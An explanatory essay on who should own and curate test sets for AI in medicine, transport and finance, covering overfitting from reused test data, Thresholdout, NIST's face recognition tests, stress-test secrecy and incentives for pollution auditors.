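# Who should own and curate the test data for AI in medicine, transport and finance

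## What it means to own and curate a test set

A test set is a collection of cases, with their correct answers, used to score a finished AI system. The cases might be X-rays in medicine, recorded or simulated traffic situations in transport, and old payments or loan applications in finance. Buyers and regulators rely on the scores because they can rarely judge a system by looking inside it. The curator collects, labels, guards and renews the cases and decides who may use them. Governments, industry consortia, universities and vendors (the companies that build or sell the systems) all do this work now, alone or together, and the choice of curator affects which products look safe.

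Suppose a hospital wants to buy software that marks tumours on chest scans. The vendor reports that the software finds 91.5% of tumours. To get that figure, it licensed scans from several clinics, paid radiologists to mark the tumours, and counted how many the software found. In this invented example, the software finds 95% of large tumours and 60% of small ones, and 90% of the tumours in the vendor's collection are large, so the overall score is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. The hospital screens people without symptoms, and half the tumours there are small, so the software will find only 77.5% of the hospital's tumours. The vendor got its higher score without cheating, and may simply have used the scans it could get.

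Training data are the cases developers use to build the system. For example, they run it on scans with marked tumours and adjust it until its marks match. The test set has to be separate because a system can reproduce the answers in its training data and still fail on a new patient.

A test set also needs a correct answer for each case. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance for vendors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, defines the reference standard as "the best available representative truth" about each patient. For a tumour the strongest evidence is a biopsy, but doctors do not biopsy people whose scans look healthy, so a panel of radiologists often supplies the answer. Radiologists disagree with one another, so FDA asks vendors how many clinicians took part, their qualifications, what information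 they had, how they settled disagreements and how much their readings varied.

In the strict sense, a sequestered test set is one that developers never see. The curator runs the system on it and returns only the results. The word also has a weaker sense. FDA asks vendors to describe the controls that keep test data "sequestered from the development process", and a company can meet that request by keeping one team's scans away from another of its own teams. Either arrangement can stop developers from training on the test data, but under the weaker one, the company that profits from a good score still chooses the cases.

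### The jobs inside ownership

"Owning" a test set covers at least nine jobs, and one body need not do them all.

| Job | What the holder does | Who does it when a vendor tests its own scan reader |
|---|---|---|
| Holding legal rights | Decides who may copy and use the data | The clinics, which license scans to the vendor |
| Collecting | Chooses which cases go in | The vendor |
| Labelling | Sets the reference standard for each case | Radiologists whom the vendor pays |
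| Guarding | Keeps cases and answers from developers | A separate team at the vendor |
| Granting access | Decides whose systems may take the test | The vendor, usually for its own product alone |
| Running the test | Feeds in the cases and computes the score | The vendor |
| Publishing | Decides which results outsiders see | The vendor, apart from any summary the regulator makes public |
| Renewing | Replaces old cases and adds new ones | The vendor, when it chooses |
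| Paying | Covers the cost of all the rest | The vendor |

The roles could also be divided so that the clinics keep their rights in the scans, a university collects and labels them, a non-profit guards them and runs the software of any vendor that applies, and a government pays. Legal title matters less than the word "ownership" suggests. A clinic may hold rights in every scan but have no say in which of them the vendor picks, while a body that guards the cases and runs the test can decide whether a product succeeds without holding title to any of them. Collecting probably gives the most power over the score, judging by the tumour arithmetic, and publishing gives the most power over what anyone learns of it.

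Splitting these jobs between organisations can make results harder to interpret. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues about tests of general AI models, separates developing an evaluation from conducting it and interpreting the result, and notes that interpretation can require detailed knowledge of how the test was built. This also applies to scans. If the university's panel marked only tumours above six millimetres, the non-profit that runs the test needs to know this before it counts a smaller mark as a false alarm.

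### Four curators and their mixtures

A government curator may be a regulator, a public laboratory or a national health service. It does not sell the products being tested, and it can sometimes obtain records that a hospital or bank would refuse to give a company. Thurnherr and colleagues list independence and information security as advantages of public bodies, and heavy use of resources as a disadvantage.

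An industry consortium is a membership body that companies and institutions in the sector largely fund or govern. Members can pool cases that no single member has enough of, and their engineers know where systems tend to fail, but the test set is also used to test the members' own systems.

Academic curators are university groups, which in medicine are often attached to a teaching hospital. They know the subject and usually publish their methods. However, their grants run out, and researchers usually earn more credit for a new dataset than for another yearly update of an old one.

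Vendors know their own products best and already employ people who could test them. Thurnherr and colleagues call it cost-effective for vendors to build their own tests, but they also note a conflict of interest, since the company that builds the test gains from a favourable result.

Hybrids are usually non-profit bodies that combine resources such as public money, company data and academic labelling. A third party outside the industry may not be independent. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that if it needs repeat business from the companies it evaluates, it has a reason to keep them happy. They also cite a comparison of nine auditing regimes in other industries, in which public bodies, or private bodies appointed by governments, tended to play a larger role where the risk was high and the information sensitive. According to the same account, too much public involvement might make the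 regime less efficient.

### How a test set loses its value

Contamination means that test cases, or close copies of them, reach a system during its development. For example, a clinic might license scans to a vendor for training and later give the curator other scans of the same patients. Capture means that a curator comes to serve the interests of those it tests, as when a non-profit with five paying vendors quietly drops the cases on which all five do badly. Drift is change in patients, roads, markets or equipment that makes old cases unrepresentative. When a hospital replaces its scanners, for instance, images from the old machines no longer resemble the ones the software receives. Update cadence is how often the curator replaces or adds cases. A curator that replaces the oldest fifth of its scans each January has an entirely new set after five years.

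Frequent renewal helps against contamination, drift and adaptive overfitting, which is the rise in scores that comes when developers adjust a system to earlier results on the same test set. But somebody has to pay for labelling the new cases, and vendors are often the ones with money. A curator who relies on them to fund renewal can end up under their influence. Renewal also makes scores harder to compare from year to year, because they are not based on the same cases.

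A test set can avoid all of these problems and still give misleading results. FDA gives the example of melanoma photographs with a ruler in the frame. If doctors at one clinic lay a ruler beside the moles that worry them, software built on that clinic's photographs may respond to the ruler instead of the mole. The mistake will not show up in a test set from the same clinic, even with different patients, because the rulers are there too. The usual remedy is external validation, or testing on data from places or periods the developer did not use. FDA generally wants test data to come from sites that played no part in development, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate.

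### Why the data are hard to share

Hospitals hold patient records under privacy law and the terms of each patient's consent, so a curator who wants a varied test set may have to negotiate with one hospital after another. The details that would make a test fairer are often the most restricted. Under the European Union's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, as amended in 2026, a vendor may process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to look for bias in a high-risk system only if other data are not enough. The vendor may not pass the data to anyone else and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, so an outside curator could not build a lasting test set on those terms.

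Synthetic data are artificial records that resemble real ones without exposing real people, so they partly solve the privacy problem. The FDA asks vendors that rely on synthetic data to explain how the data were generated and why they suit the purpose. This is sensible because a generator built on scans from two clinics may produce many new patients who all resemble the patients at those clinics.

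In transport, recordings of rare dangerous events are scarce. A test fleet can cover an enormous distance without a child running out between parked cars at dusk, and nobody can safely stage that on a public road. The companies with the largest fleets have probably recorded the most of these events, but they have little commercial reason to share them with rivals. Recordings are also hard to use as tests, because if the tested car brakes earlier than the original one did, everyone else on the road would react differently. Curators therefore build scenario databases, which are collections of described traffic situations, and use them to create tests for simulators and tracks.

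Banks have to keep customers' transactions confidential, and each bank sees only its own part of a payment that passes through several. The correct answers arrive late or never, because a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays and does not find out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Criminals' methods and market conditions also change, so a collection of card frauds from 2021 would be a weak test of a fraud detector in 2026.

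### Who assembles the test data today

By default, the vendor assembles the test data and runs the test, and a regulator reads the results. Medical device regulation in the US follows this pattern closely. FDA asks the vendor which sites supplied the cases and when, how it kept test data apart from development, and how performance differs among groups of patients. FDA staff can question all of this evidence, but the vendor still supplies it. *Ecosystem Capabilities for Total Product Lifecycle Oversight of AI/ML Medical Devices* (Amador, 2025) describes this as a two-party arrangement in which vendors lack varied data from different clinical settings and only large vendors can afford independent validation. Amador works for a compliance firm and argues for shared testing facilities, so this criticism comes from an interested party, but the paper's account of who does what agrees with FDA's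 own.

FDA's draft guidance makes recommendations that do not bind vendors. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027, but FDA has placed the final version of this guidance on the lower-priority B-list of its planned documents. FDA does not regulate software that falls outside the legal definition of a device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, such software includes electronic patient records and hospital administration tools.

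The vendor's role continues after approval. FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans in which a vendor describes future software changes in advance so that it need not make a new submission for each one. In a note on such plans, the law firm King & Spalding repeats the principle that test data should generally come from several sites that supplied no training data. The approach to devices that use generative AI is still open. In an August discussion paper, FDA (2026) asked how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

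The EU's AI Act also makes the vendor responsible for testing and for the quality of the test data. A notified body, an organisation that a government has designated to check products, may then examine the evidence. The 2026 amendment clarified that if the law on a kind of product lets the vendor rely on agreed standards instead, high-risk status does not by itself require the vendor to use a notified body.

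Most of these duties have not yet taken effect. The European Union postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the National Law Review, the date for credit assessment moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI inside products such as medical devices is now 2 August 2028. A type of system lawfully on the market before its date can generally stay there without meeting the new requirements as long as the vendor leaves its design unchanged, even if the patients or borrowers it assesses have changed.

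Medical devices may largely leave this scheme before it applies to them. The European Commission (2025) proposed to amend the Act's list of product laws, and according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025), medical devices would move from Section A to Section B. Most of the Act does not apply directly to Section B products; lawmakers are to write matching requirements into each sector's law later. The European Parliament's health committee voted on the wider device reform on 3 December 2026, and RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* says its version largely keeps the Commission's proposal. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German inspection companies, warned the same day about fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act. Its members sell such checks, but it is right about the direction of the changes.

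The Act already lists transport, including civil aviation and motor vehicles, in Section B. The European Union left civil aviation to aviation law, and motor vehicles are treated the same way, so the detailed rules for testing a self-driving car in Europe belong in vehicle-approval law. In the United States, carmakers have long certified their own vehicles against federal safety standards instead of seeking approval first.

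Banking departs from the pattern because banks are expected to test the systems they use. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US regulators issued jointly in April 2026, sound practice is for a bank to validate the models it buys as well as those it builds. It may have to validate a purchased model without the vendor's code, data or methodology, by comparing the model's outputs with what later happened. The developers of an in-house model may test it themselves. The regulators want "effective challenge" from experts independent enough to stay objective, but they say the quality of a validation depends on its rigour, not on where the reviewers sit in the organisation.

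The guidance is not enforceable and leaves out generative AI and AI agents, and the regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), also withdrew a 2021 statement on banks' anti-money-laundering models and announced a coming request for information about banks' use of AI. A bank that checks a purchased model against its own past customers has at least chosen the test cases itself. But it has only one lending history and will probably test next year's model on many of the same borrowers.

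## How reuse makes a test set unreliable

Every test score contains some luck, because another sample of patients or payments from the same source would have given a slightly different result. A curator that uses the test set once can calculate how much luck is likely to have affected the score. But developers who submit repeatedly can keep whatever changes happened to suit those particular cases. This is called adaptive overfitting, and it can happen even if the developers never see a test case.

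### The noise in one score

Suppose that a system gets any new case right with probability p, and the curator scores it on n independent cases. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the score and p, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 90% and n = 1,000, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000) = 0.0095, about 0.95 percentage points. Roughly 95% of such scores will fall within two standard errors of the true value, between 88% and 92%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many cases.

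Now suppose that developers submit 100 systems, all exactly 90% accurate, and that their errors are independent. The best of 100 results on a bell curve lies on average 2.5 standard errors above the mean, which here is about 2.4 percentage points. A buyer who picks the system with the top score will therefore expect about 92.4% accuracy but get 90%.

The noise is worse for sensitivity, the share of sick patients whom the software flags. If only 100 of the 1,000 patients have the disease and the true sensitivity is 90%, n is 100 and the standard error is 3 points. Using the bell curve, the best of 100 equally good systems would score 7.5 points too high, but an exact calculation gives 6.7 because scores cannot go above 100%. A product that misses 10 cancers in 100 would therefore appear to miss about three.

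Real submissions are rarely independent. Successive versions of a model that reads scans mostly miss the same tumours, so their scores are correlated, and luck inflates the best score less than it would if the versions were independent.

### When developers learn from their scores

A curator can allow for this kind of luck if developers fix all their submissions before they see any results. With k questions fixed in advance and n test cases, the largest error among the answers grows roughly as √(ln k/n). Going from 100 questions to 10,000 doubles ln k, so the error grows by only 41%. If developers choose each question after seeing the earlier answers, the error can grow as fast as √(k/n), and the same increase in questions makes it ten times as large, unless the scores become meaningless first. According to *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, a curator who reports plain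 scores can hold the error steady for fixed questions by increasing the number of cases in proportion to the logarithm of the number of questions. For adaptive questions, the number of cases may have to grow in proportion to the number of questions, which is no better than collecting a new test set for each one.

A simple attack on a test of 1,000 yes/no cases shows what causes the faster growth. The attacker knows nothing about the cases.

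1. The attacker submits 100 random lists of answers. Each scores about 50%, give or take 1.6 points.
2. The attacker reverses every answer in the lists that scored below 50%. The 100 lists now average 51.3%.
3. For each case, the attacker takes the answer that most of the lists give, and submits the result.

This final list scores about 60%. In a typical case the right answer leads by only 2.5 votes, while chance alone spreads the margin by about 10 votes either way, but that small lead is enough to win 60% of the time. On new cases the attacker would be back at 50%. Picking the luckiest single list gains far less, and its gain almost stops growing:

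| Scores released | Best single random list | Majority vote | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 400 | 55% | 69% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |

While k is well below n, the false gain from the vote is roughly √(k/n)/π.

A vendor could inflate its result on a secret test set using only the scores it gets back. It could write software that turns the pixels of any scan into an arbitrary yes or no, submit 100 versions that do this differently, and build a final version that takes a majority vote among those that scored better than chance.

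Few vendors would do this on purpose, but ordinary development can have a similar effect. Dwork and colleagues generated 20,000 artificial records, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random yes/no label, so no model could truly be more than 50% accurate. They used half the records for training and half as a test set. They looked for measurements that correlated with the label in the training half, kept those whose correlation had the same sign in the test half, and combined them into a model. With 500 measurements selected, the model scored over 63% on the test half. The score was inflated by more than 13 points because the test data had been used to choose the measurements, a step that looks like good practice.

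### Thresholdout

One remedy is to reveal less about the test data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a procedure for this called Thresholdout.

1. The curator holds a training set that developers may study freely and a test set that they may not see. It chooses a threshold, such as 4 points, an amount of random noise and a budget.
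2. For each submission, it computes the score on both sets.
3. If the two scores differ by less than the threshold, which the curator blurs with a little noise, it returns the training score. Developers could have computed that themselves, so they learn only that the system has not overfitted to the training set.
4. If the scores differ by more, the curator returns the test score with noise added and takes one unit from the budget.
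5. When the budget runs out, the curator stops answering.

Against the voting attack, with 1,000 cases in each set and a 4-point threshold, the curator would return the training score for about 93 of the 100 random lists. For the other seven or so, the training and test scores would differ by more than 4 points by chance, which would use up some of the budget. The attacker's vote would then be fitted almost entirely to the training set. It would score nearly 60% there and about 50% on the test set, and the curator would return a figure near 50%.

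The mathematical guarantee comes from differential privacy, which computer scientists developed to protect personal data. A procedure is differentially private if changing any one record barely alters the probability of any answer. If developers cannot detect the influence of a single case, they have little to tune their systems to. In theory, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the test set, as long as the number of answers that count against the budget grows more slowly than the square of that size.

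In the experiment with random records, Thresholdout stopped the false gain, though the accuracy it reported could be off by up to 4 points, the size of the threshold. When Dwork and colleagues gave 20 of the measurements a real connection to the label, developers could still find a good model. However, the experiment used weaker settings than the proof requires. For 100 questions, an error of at most one point and a 5% chance of failure, the leading term in the proof's formula for the number of cases needed is ln(100/0.05)/0.01², or about 76,000. The formula multiplies this by a factor for the budget and a constant that the theorem doesn't specify.

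Thresholdout is also poorly suited to external validation. If the training scans come from one group of hospitals and the test scans from another, many systems will score differently on the two sets for reasons unrelated to overfitting. Each of these differences uses up some of the budget, and the curator may soon have to stop answering queries.

Medical tests add a further difficulty because they often report the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the software gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC compares pairs of patients, so one patient can affect many comparisons. In a set with 100 sick patients, changing one of them can move the AUC by as much as 0.01, however many healthy patients the set contains, and the noise has to be large enough to hide a change of that size.

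Alexej Gossmann, a researcher at FDA, and his colleagues adapted Thresholdout to AUC. In a talk reported by Borfitz (2019) in *Working Out The Riddles Of Adaptive Machine Learning*, Gossmann said that repeated use of a test set will eventually lead to overfitting, and that Thresholdout, which he called "randomization in a tricky way", left a much narrower gap between reported and true AUC than unrestricted access did. The method is attractive in medicine because labelled cases are scarce, but that scarcity also makes it hard to use. Gossmann and colleagues wrote in a later paper that such methods need test sets too large for many fields, or very large amounts of noise.

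### Pass or fail for software updates

In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues wanted a method that would work with the few hundred cases a medical curator may have. A vendor submits one update after another, and the curator tells the vendor only whether each one is approved.

A pass/fail result reveals far less than an exact score. A score on 1,000 cases can take 1,001 values, so it can carry about as much information as ten pass/fail results. But information also accumulates over repeated pass/fail results, because the vendor may base each update on the earlier ones. There are two possible second updates, depending on whether the first passed, four possible third updates, and so on. A series of 15 updates therefore has 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 possible tests, although the curator will run only 15.

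The simplest protection, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk of error equally among all the possible tests. If the curator accepts a 10% risk of ever approving a bad update, the risk allowed for each test is about three in a million. Hardly any updates, even good ones, can meet that standard on a small test set.

To reduce the waste, Feng and colleagues have the curator transfer a passing update's share of the permitted risk to later tests. The curator can also allow for similarity between successive updates, since two nearly identical versions offer fewer chances for a lucky pass than two unrelated ones. In the most powerful variant, the vendor specifies in advance how it expects to produce future updates. The vendor may depart from the plan, but the closer it stays, the easier it is for a good update to pass. This would suit FDA's change control plans, in which vendors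 already describe future changes.

The first simulation was of a vendor who tries to overfit to the test set, which had 100 cases. The starting model was already the best possible, so all 50 proposed changes made it worse. A curator who tested each change separately at the usual 10% significance level approved at least one inferior update 75% of the time. The corrected methods kept that risk at 10%. On average, the curator who tested changes separately concluded that AUC had risen by at least 0.02 when it had fallen by 0.025.

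A second simulation gave a well-meaning vendor 15 chances to update its software, with a test set of 800 cases. On average, two updates passed under the plain Bonferroni correction and 5.5 passed under the variant with an advance plan. The methods ranked in the same order on real intensive-care records, but the differences were smaller. In that test, the software had to predict a dangerous fall in blood pressure 30 minutes ahead, and the test set had 500 admissions.

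Vendors learn very little from a pass-or-fail result. When an update fails, the company does not find out whether it narrowly missed the threshold or did badly in one group of patients, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that developers often want more detail. A pass or fail is probably enough for a regulator approving updates, but a hospital choosing between two products that both passed needs more information to compare them.

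### What happened in 120 competitions

Overfitting from reuse seems to be less common in practice than the theory suggests. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a set of data. Kaggle divides each test set into a public and a private part, and contestants do not know which cases belong to which. They see only their public scores during the competition, but the private scores decide the winner. If contestants have overfitted to the public part, their public scores should be higher than their private ones.

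The competitions mostly showed little overfitting to the public test cases, even though each had at least 1,000 submissions and one had more than 35,000. As public scores rose, private scores rose with them. Among the top tenth of submissions, which had presumably adapted most to the public cases, some competitions showed signs of overfitting, but the effect was usually less than one percentage point. A finer statistical test found more gaps between public and private scores than chance alone would produce, but it wrongly assumed that submissions were independent.

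Among the 34 competitions scored by simple accuracy, five had large gaps. In one, the organisers had not divided the cases at random. Three had a public or private part with between 90 and 209 cases. The fifth had about 4,000 brain recordings, but they came from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues do not count these as examples of adaptive overfitting. They suggest 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum for protection against it, and think that differences between the test data and the data a system meets later may be a more pressing problem than reuse.

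This is good evidence that a curator with a large test set need not worry much about honest developers. It applies less well to a safety test with a few hundred cases. The public parts of the four busiest competitions had between about 3,000 and 530,000 cases, and the problems appeared where the numbers were small. The brain recordings are a particular warning for medicine and transport, because 4,000 images from seven patients, or 4,000 moments from seven drives, provide much less independent evidence than 4,000 from different patients or drives. A gap of one percentage point also matters more when the score is sensitivity, since it means one more missed cancer for every 100 patients who have the disease.

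Vendors also have different incentives from Kaggle's contestants. The contestants knew that a private set would decide the prize, so overfitting to the public one would only have hurt them. A vendor whose sales or approval depend on the reused set gains from a higher score even if its system hasn't improved. A curator can recreate Kaggle's arrangement by giving feedback on one set and basing the decision on another that it uses only once, but it then has to pay for both.

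### NIST's face recognition tests

For years, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, has run the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, a sequestered test with limits on reuse. It has a one-to-one part, in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person, and a one-to-many part, in which software searches a large collection for a face. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that the one-to-one test had covered more than 350 algorithms by March 2026.

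Developers send NIST compiled software, which NIST runs on its own computers. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*, by NIST staff Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), explains that NIST supplies no training images and that the software may not adapt to the images it receives or contact outside servers. If NIST catches a program trying to contact one, it stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes its reports.

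NIST used to hold a test every two to four years. When it moved to continuous testing, it limited each developer to one submission every 120 days, as Identity Week's *NIST to hold new round of face recognition algorithm evaluation* reported. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a web page last updated in April 2025, gives the current limit as one submission every four calendar months for each of the main tests. Grother and colleagues say the limit is meant to slow developers' tuning to the test data and to save computing time. At three submissions a year, a developer would need more than 33 years to collect the 100 scores for the voting attack. Participants must also write from an organisation's own email address and have a real web presence, which makes it harder to get extra submissions under other names.

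NIST reserves the right to change the four-month limit at any time. It announced that it would reset the clock for all participants in *IREX 10*, a related iris recognition test with the same limit, when that test reopened on 30 November 2026. Entry conditions change as well. In *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*, Singal (2026) reported in October that newcomers to the one-to-many test must first reach a minimum accuracy in one-to-one matching.

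NIST's reports name the developers and give error rates for particular groups of people and kinds of image, which is far more detail than a pass or fail. NIST can publish this much partly because its test sets are very large. The iris test runs up to 700,000 searches against a collection of 500,000 people. If that many searches were independent, the standard error would be less than a tenth of a percentage point. The face test measures errors at a false match rate of one in a million, which takes many millions of comparisons.

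A medical curator could easily copy NIST's submission limit and ban on outside connections, but not the size of its test set. NIST can use photographs from visas, border crossings and police records, where the government has already recorded who each person is. A medical image may need a biopsy to confirm the diagnosis. NIST's test also depends on a single laboratory, and both face and iris testing stopped in the summer of 2025 for a system upgrade, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*.

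### When to renew a test set

A curator may need new cases because developers have learned about the old ones from their scores, because the old cases have leaked, or because the world has changed. Each reason calls for a different schedule for replacing cases.

To judge how much reuse has weakened a test set, the curator should count the scores it has released, since the set's age matters little here. The formula for the voting attack gives a cautious limit. To keep the false gain below about one point, a curator can release roughly one exact score for every 1,000 cases, so a set of 10,000 cases would need replacing after about ten scores. The Kaggle results suggest that honest developers do much less damage, and a curator can release more results if it gives only pass/fail answers or adds noise to the scores. A curator who trusts its participants might therefore allow hundreds of scores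 on a large set, but should be strict with a small set used to decide which products reach the market. Counting is harder if the curator draws different tests from one pool, because some cases may be used much more often than others. MIDRC, a US collection of medical images, has a measure of such reuse.

Test cases can leak at any time. A public test set is exposed from its first day, and its cases may end up in the training data of language models. A sequestered set may stay safe for a decade and then suddenly lose its value when somebody copies the files. Once cases have leaked, the curator should withdraw all of them at once, because replacing them gradually would leave many in use for years.

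A curator may not hear about a leak, so it helps to keep some cases from the same source as the test set in reserve and occasionally run a system on both sets. A much higher score on the test set suggests contamination or adaptive overfitting. However, if each set has 1,000 cases and the system is 90% accurate, a gap of less than about 2.6 percentage points cannot be distinguished from random variation.

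Even an unused test set can go out of date as real-world data drifts. NIST tracks how the share of very poor iris images varies with the year of capture, and says that better cameras and conditions have probably improved the pictures. If so, an old set would contain a higher share of blinking and moving eyes than current images do. A curator can update a set gradually when conditions change slowly, but should not wait for the next scheduled update after a sudden change.

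After renewing a test set, the curator can keep scores comparable by rerunning recent systems on the new set. NIST's policy is to do this with each developer's two latest algorithms, and it does not normally test older ones on new data.

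## Who pays and who sees the test

Secrecy helps protect a test set, but a company that can't tell whether it will pass may hold back a good product. Economists have studied this problem in bank stress tests, in which a regulator estimates how much a bank would lose in a crisis and restricts banks that would lose too much.

### Secret tests and cautious companies

In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), Leitner and Williams asked whether regulators should show banks the models behind these estimates. Lawmakers are now challenging a Federal Reserve proposal to reveal more about its models, according to Compliance Alliance's *Oops! All Answer Key*.

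In the theory, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. It knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, while the regulator has only a noisy estimate. The bank always prefers the risky asset, but society benefits from it only if its crisis value is high enough. The bank passes the test automatically if it chooses the safe asset. Otherwise, it passes if the regulator's estimate is above a pass mark. If it fails, it has to switch to the safe asset and suffers a further cost, such as a fall in its share price.

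If the regulator reveals its estimate, the bank buys any risky asset that will pass, even one it knows to be bad. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank has to guess. Let p be its chance of passing, u its gain if it passes and c its cost if it fails. It buys the risky asset when

pu − (1 − p)c ≥ 0

which means that p must be at least c/(u + c). Bad assets are less likely to pass, so the bank avoids the worst of them. But if failing is very costly, it avoids some good ones too.

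Some invented numbers show both effects. Suppose a bank is offered one good, one middling and one harmful asset, worth 10, 4 and −10 to society. Their chances of passing are 95%, 70% and 20% on a hard test, and 99%, 85% and 40% on an easier one. The bank gains 1 from any asset that passes.

| Test | Bank's cost of failing | Assets the bank tries to buy | Expected value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
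| Hard, revealed | Any | Whichever will pass | 10.3 |
| Hard, secret | 1 | Good and middling | 12.3 |
| Hard, secret | 4 | Good only | 9.5 |
| Easier, secret | 4 | Good and middling | 13.3 |

When failing costs 4, the bank wants an 80% chance of passing and gives up the middling asset, so secrecy does worse than disclosure. The regulator can fix this by making the test easier. Leitner and Williams prove that a regulator who can set the pass mark freely always does better with full secrecy than with full disclosure. If the pass mark is fixed, disclosure is better when secrecy would make the bank too cautious.

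Disclosure can also be better when one pass mark applies to very different banks. Suppose failing costs half the banks 0.1 and the other half 30. Under secrecy, the first group will try to buy anything, while the second wants a 97% chance of passing. The average value to society is then 5.2 with the hard test and 9.6 with the easier one. If the regulator uses the hard test and reveals its estimates, the average is 10.3.

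A regulator may also do best by revealing a little. For example, it could tell the bank only when the regulator's estimate of the asset is very high. A bank that isn't told this infers that the estimate is lower and takes more care. The drawback is that a bank that is told will buy the asset even if it knows the regulator has overrated it. In the 2023 published version, Leitner and Williams say that some disclosure may be best if banks have a strong appetite for risk or if capital shortages do little damage.

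### Applying the theory to a test set

The theory can apply to a vendor deciding whether to submit a new scan reader for approval. In this case, the regulator's estimate is the product's score on the curator's scans. A vendor that has those scans can calculate the score in advance and submit any product that will pass. A vendor without them has to rely on what it knows about the product's faults.

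Secrecy helps in this way only if the vendor knows something about its product that the curator doesn't. A small company with scans from two clinics may not know how its software performs elsewhere, so a secret test will do little to make it hold back a bad product.

Vendors must also face a penalty for failing. If a vendor can retake the test privately the next morning, that penalty, c, is close to zero and the vendor might as well submit everything. NIST increases the penalty for a poor result by making developers wait four months between submissions and by naming them.

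The curator also needs some freedom over the pass mark, and the vendors should be fairly similar. A failed test could close a start-up but barely affect a large scanner maker. If both face the same pass mark, secrecy may discourage the start-up from submitting good products without discouraging the large company from submitting bad ones.

In the theory, the regulator's estimate is just as accurate after the bank has seen it, but a test set becomes less accurate once vendors have the cases. The theory therefore understates the harm of publishing the cases.

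The Federal Reserve's secret is closer to a scoring method than to a set of cases. A medical curator could safely publish much of its method, including the pass mark, the mix of tumour sizes, the makes of scanner and the labelling rules, and still keep the scans secret. This would reassure cautious vendors without giving them the answers. The curator could also release a few sample scans, but vendors might then concentrate on the kinds of scan in the sample. Leitner and Williams warn of a similar risk in banking. If a regulator illustrates its models on hypothetical loan portfolios, too many banks may invest in those portfolios because they know how the regulator will judge them.

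The theory also assumes that the regulator wants what is best for society. A captured curator does not, and secrecy makes its choices harder for outsiders to check. Who pays a curator therefore matters more when it keeps more secret.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on payment comes from pollution audits of factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised experiment with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, Gujarat had required certain highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year and measured emissions. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an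 audit, and a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of them to a new system.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a fee from the plant.
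3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat visits earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass without looking odd. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

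The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the improvement.

The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because they cut water pollution. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the cuts came from the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Duflo and colleagues put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and, more tentatively, the benefit at $7,300.

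The experiment made all four changes at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but it applied to every plant in the new system at the same time. Two years may also have been too short for auditors and the engineering colleges to start colluding. Research funds paid for the central pool, so the experiment did not test whether the system would work with a levy on the plants.

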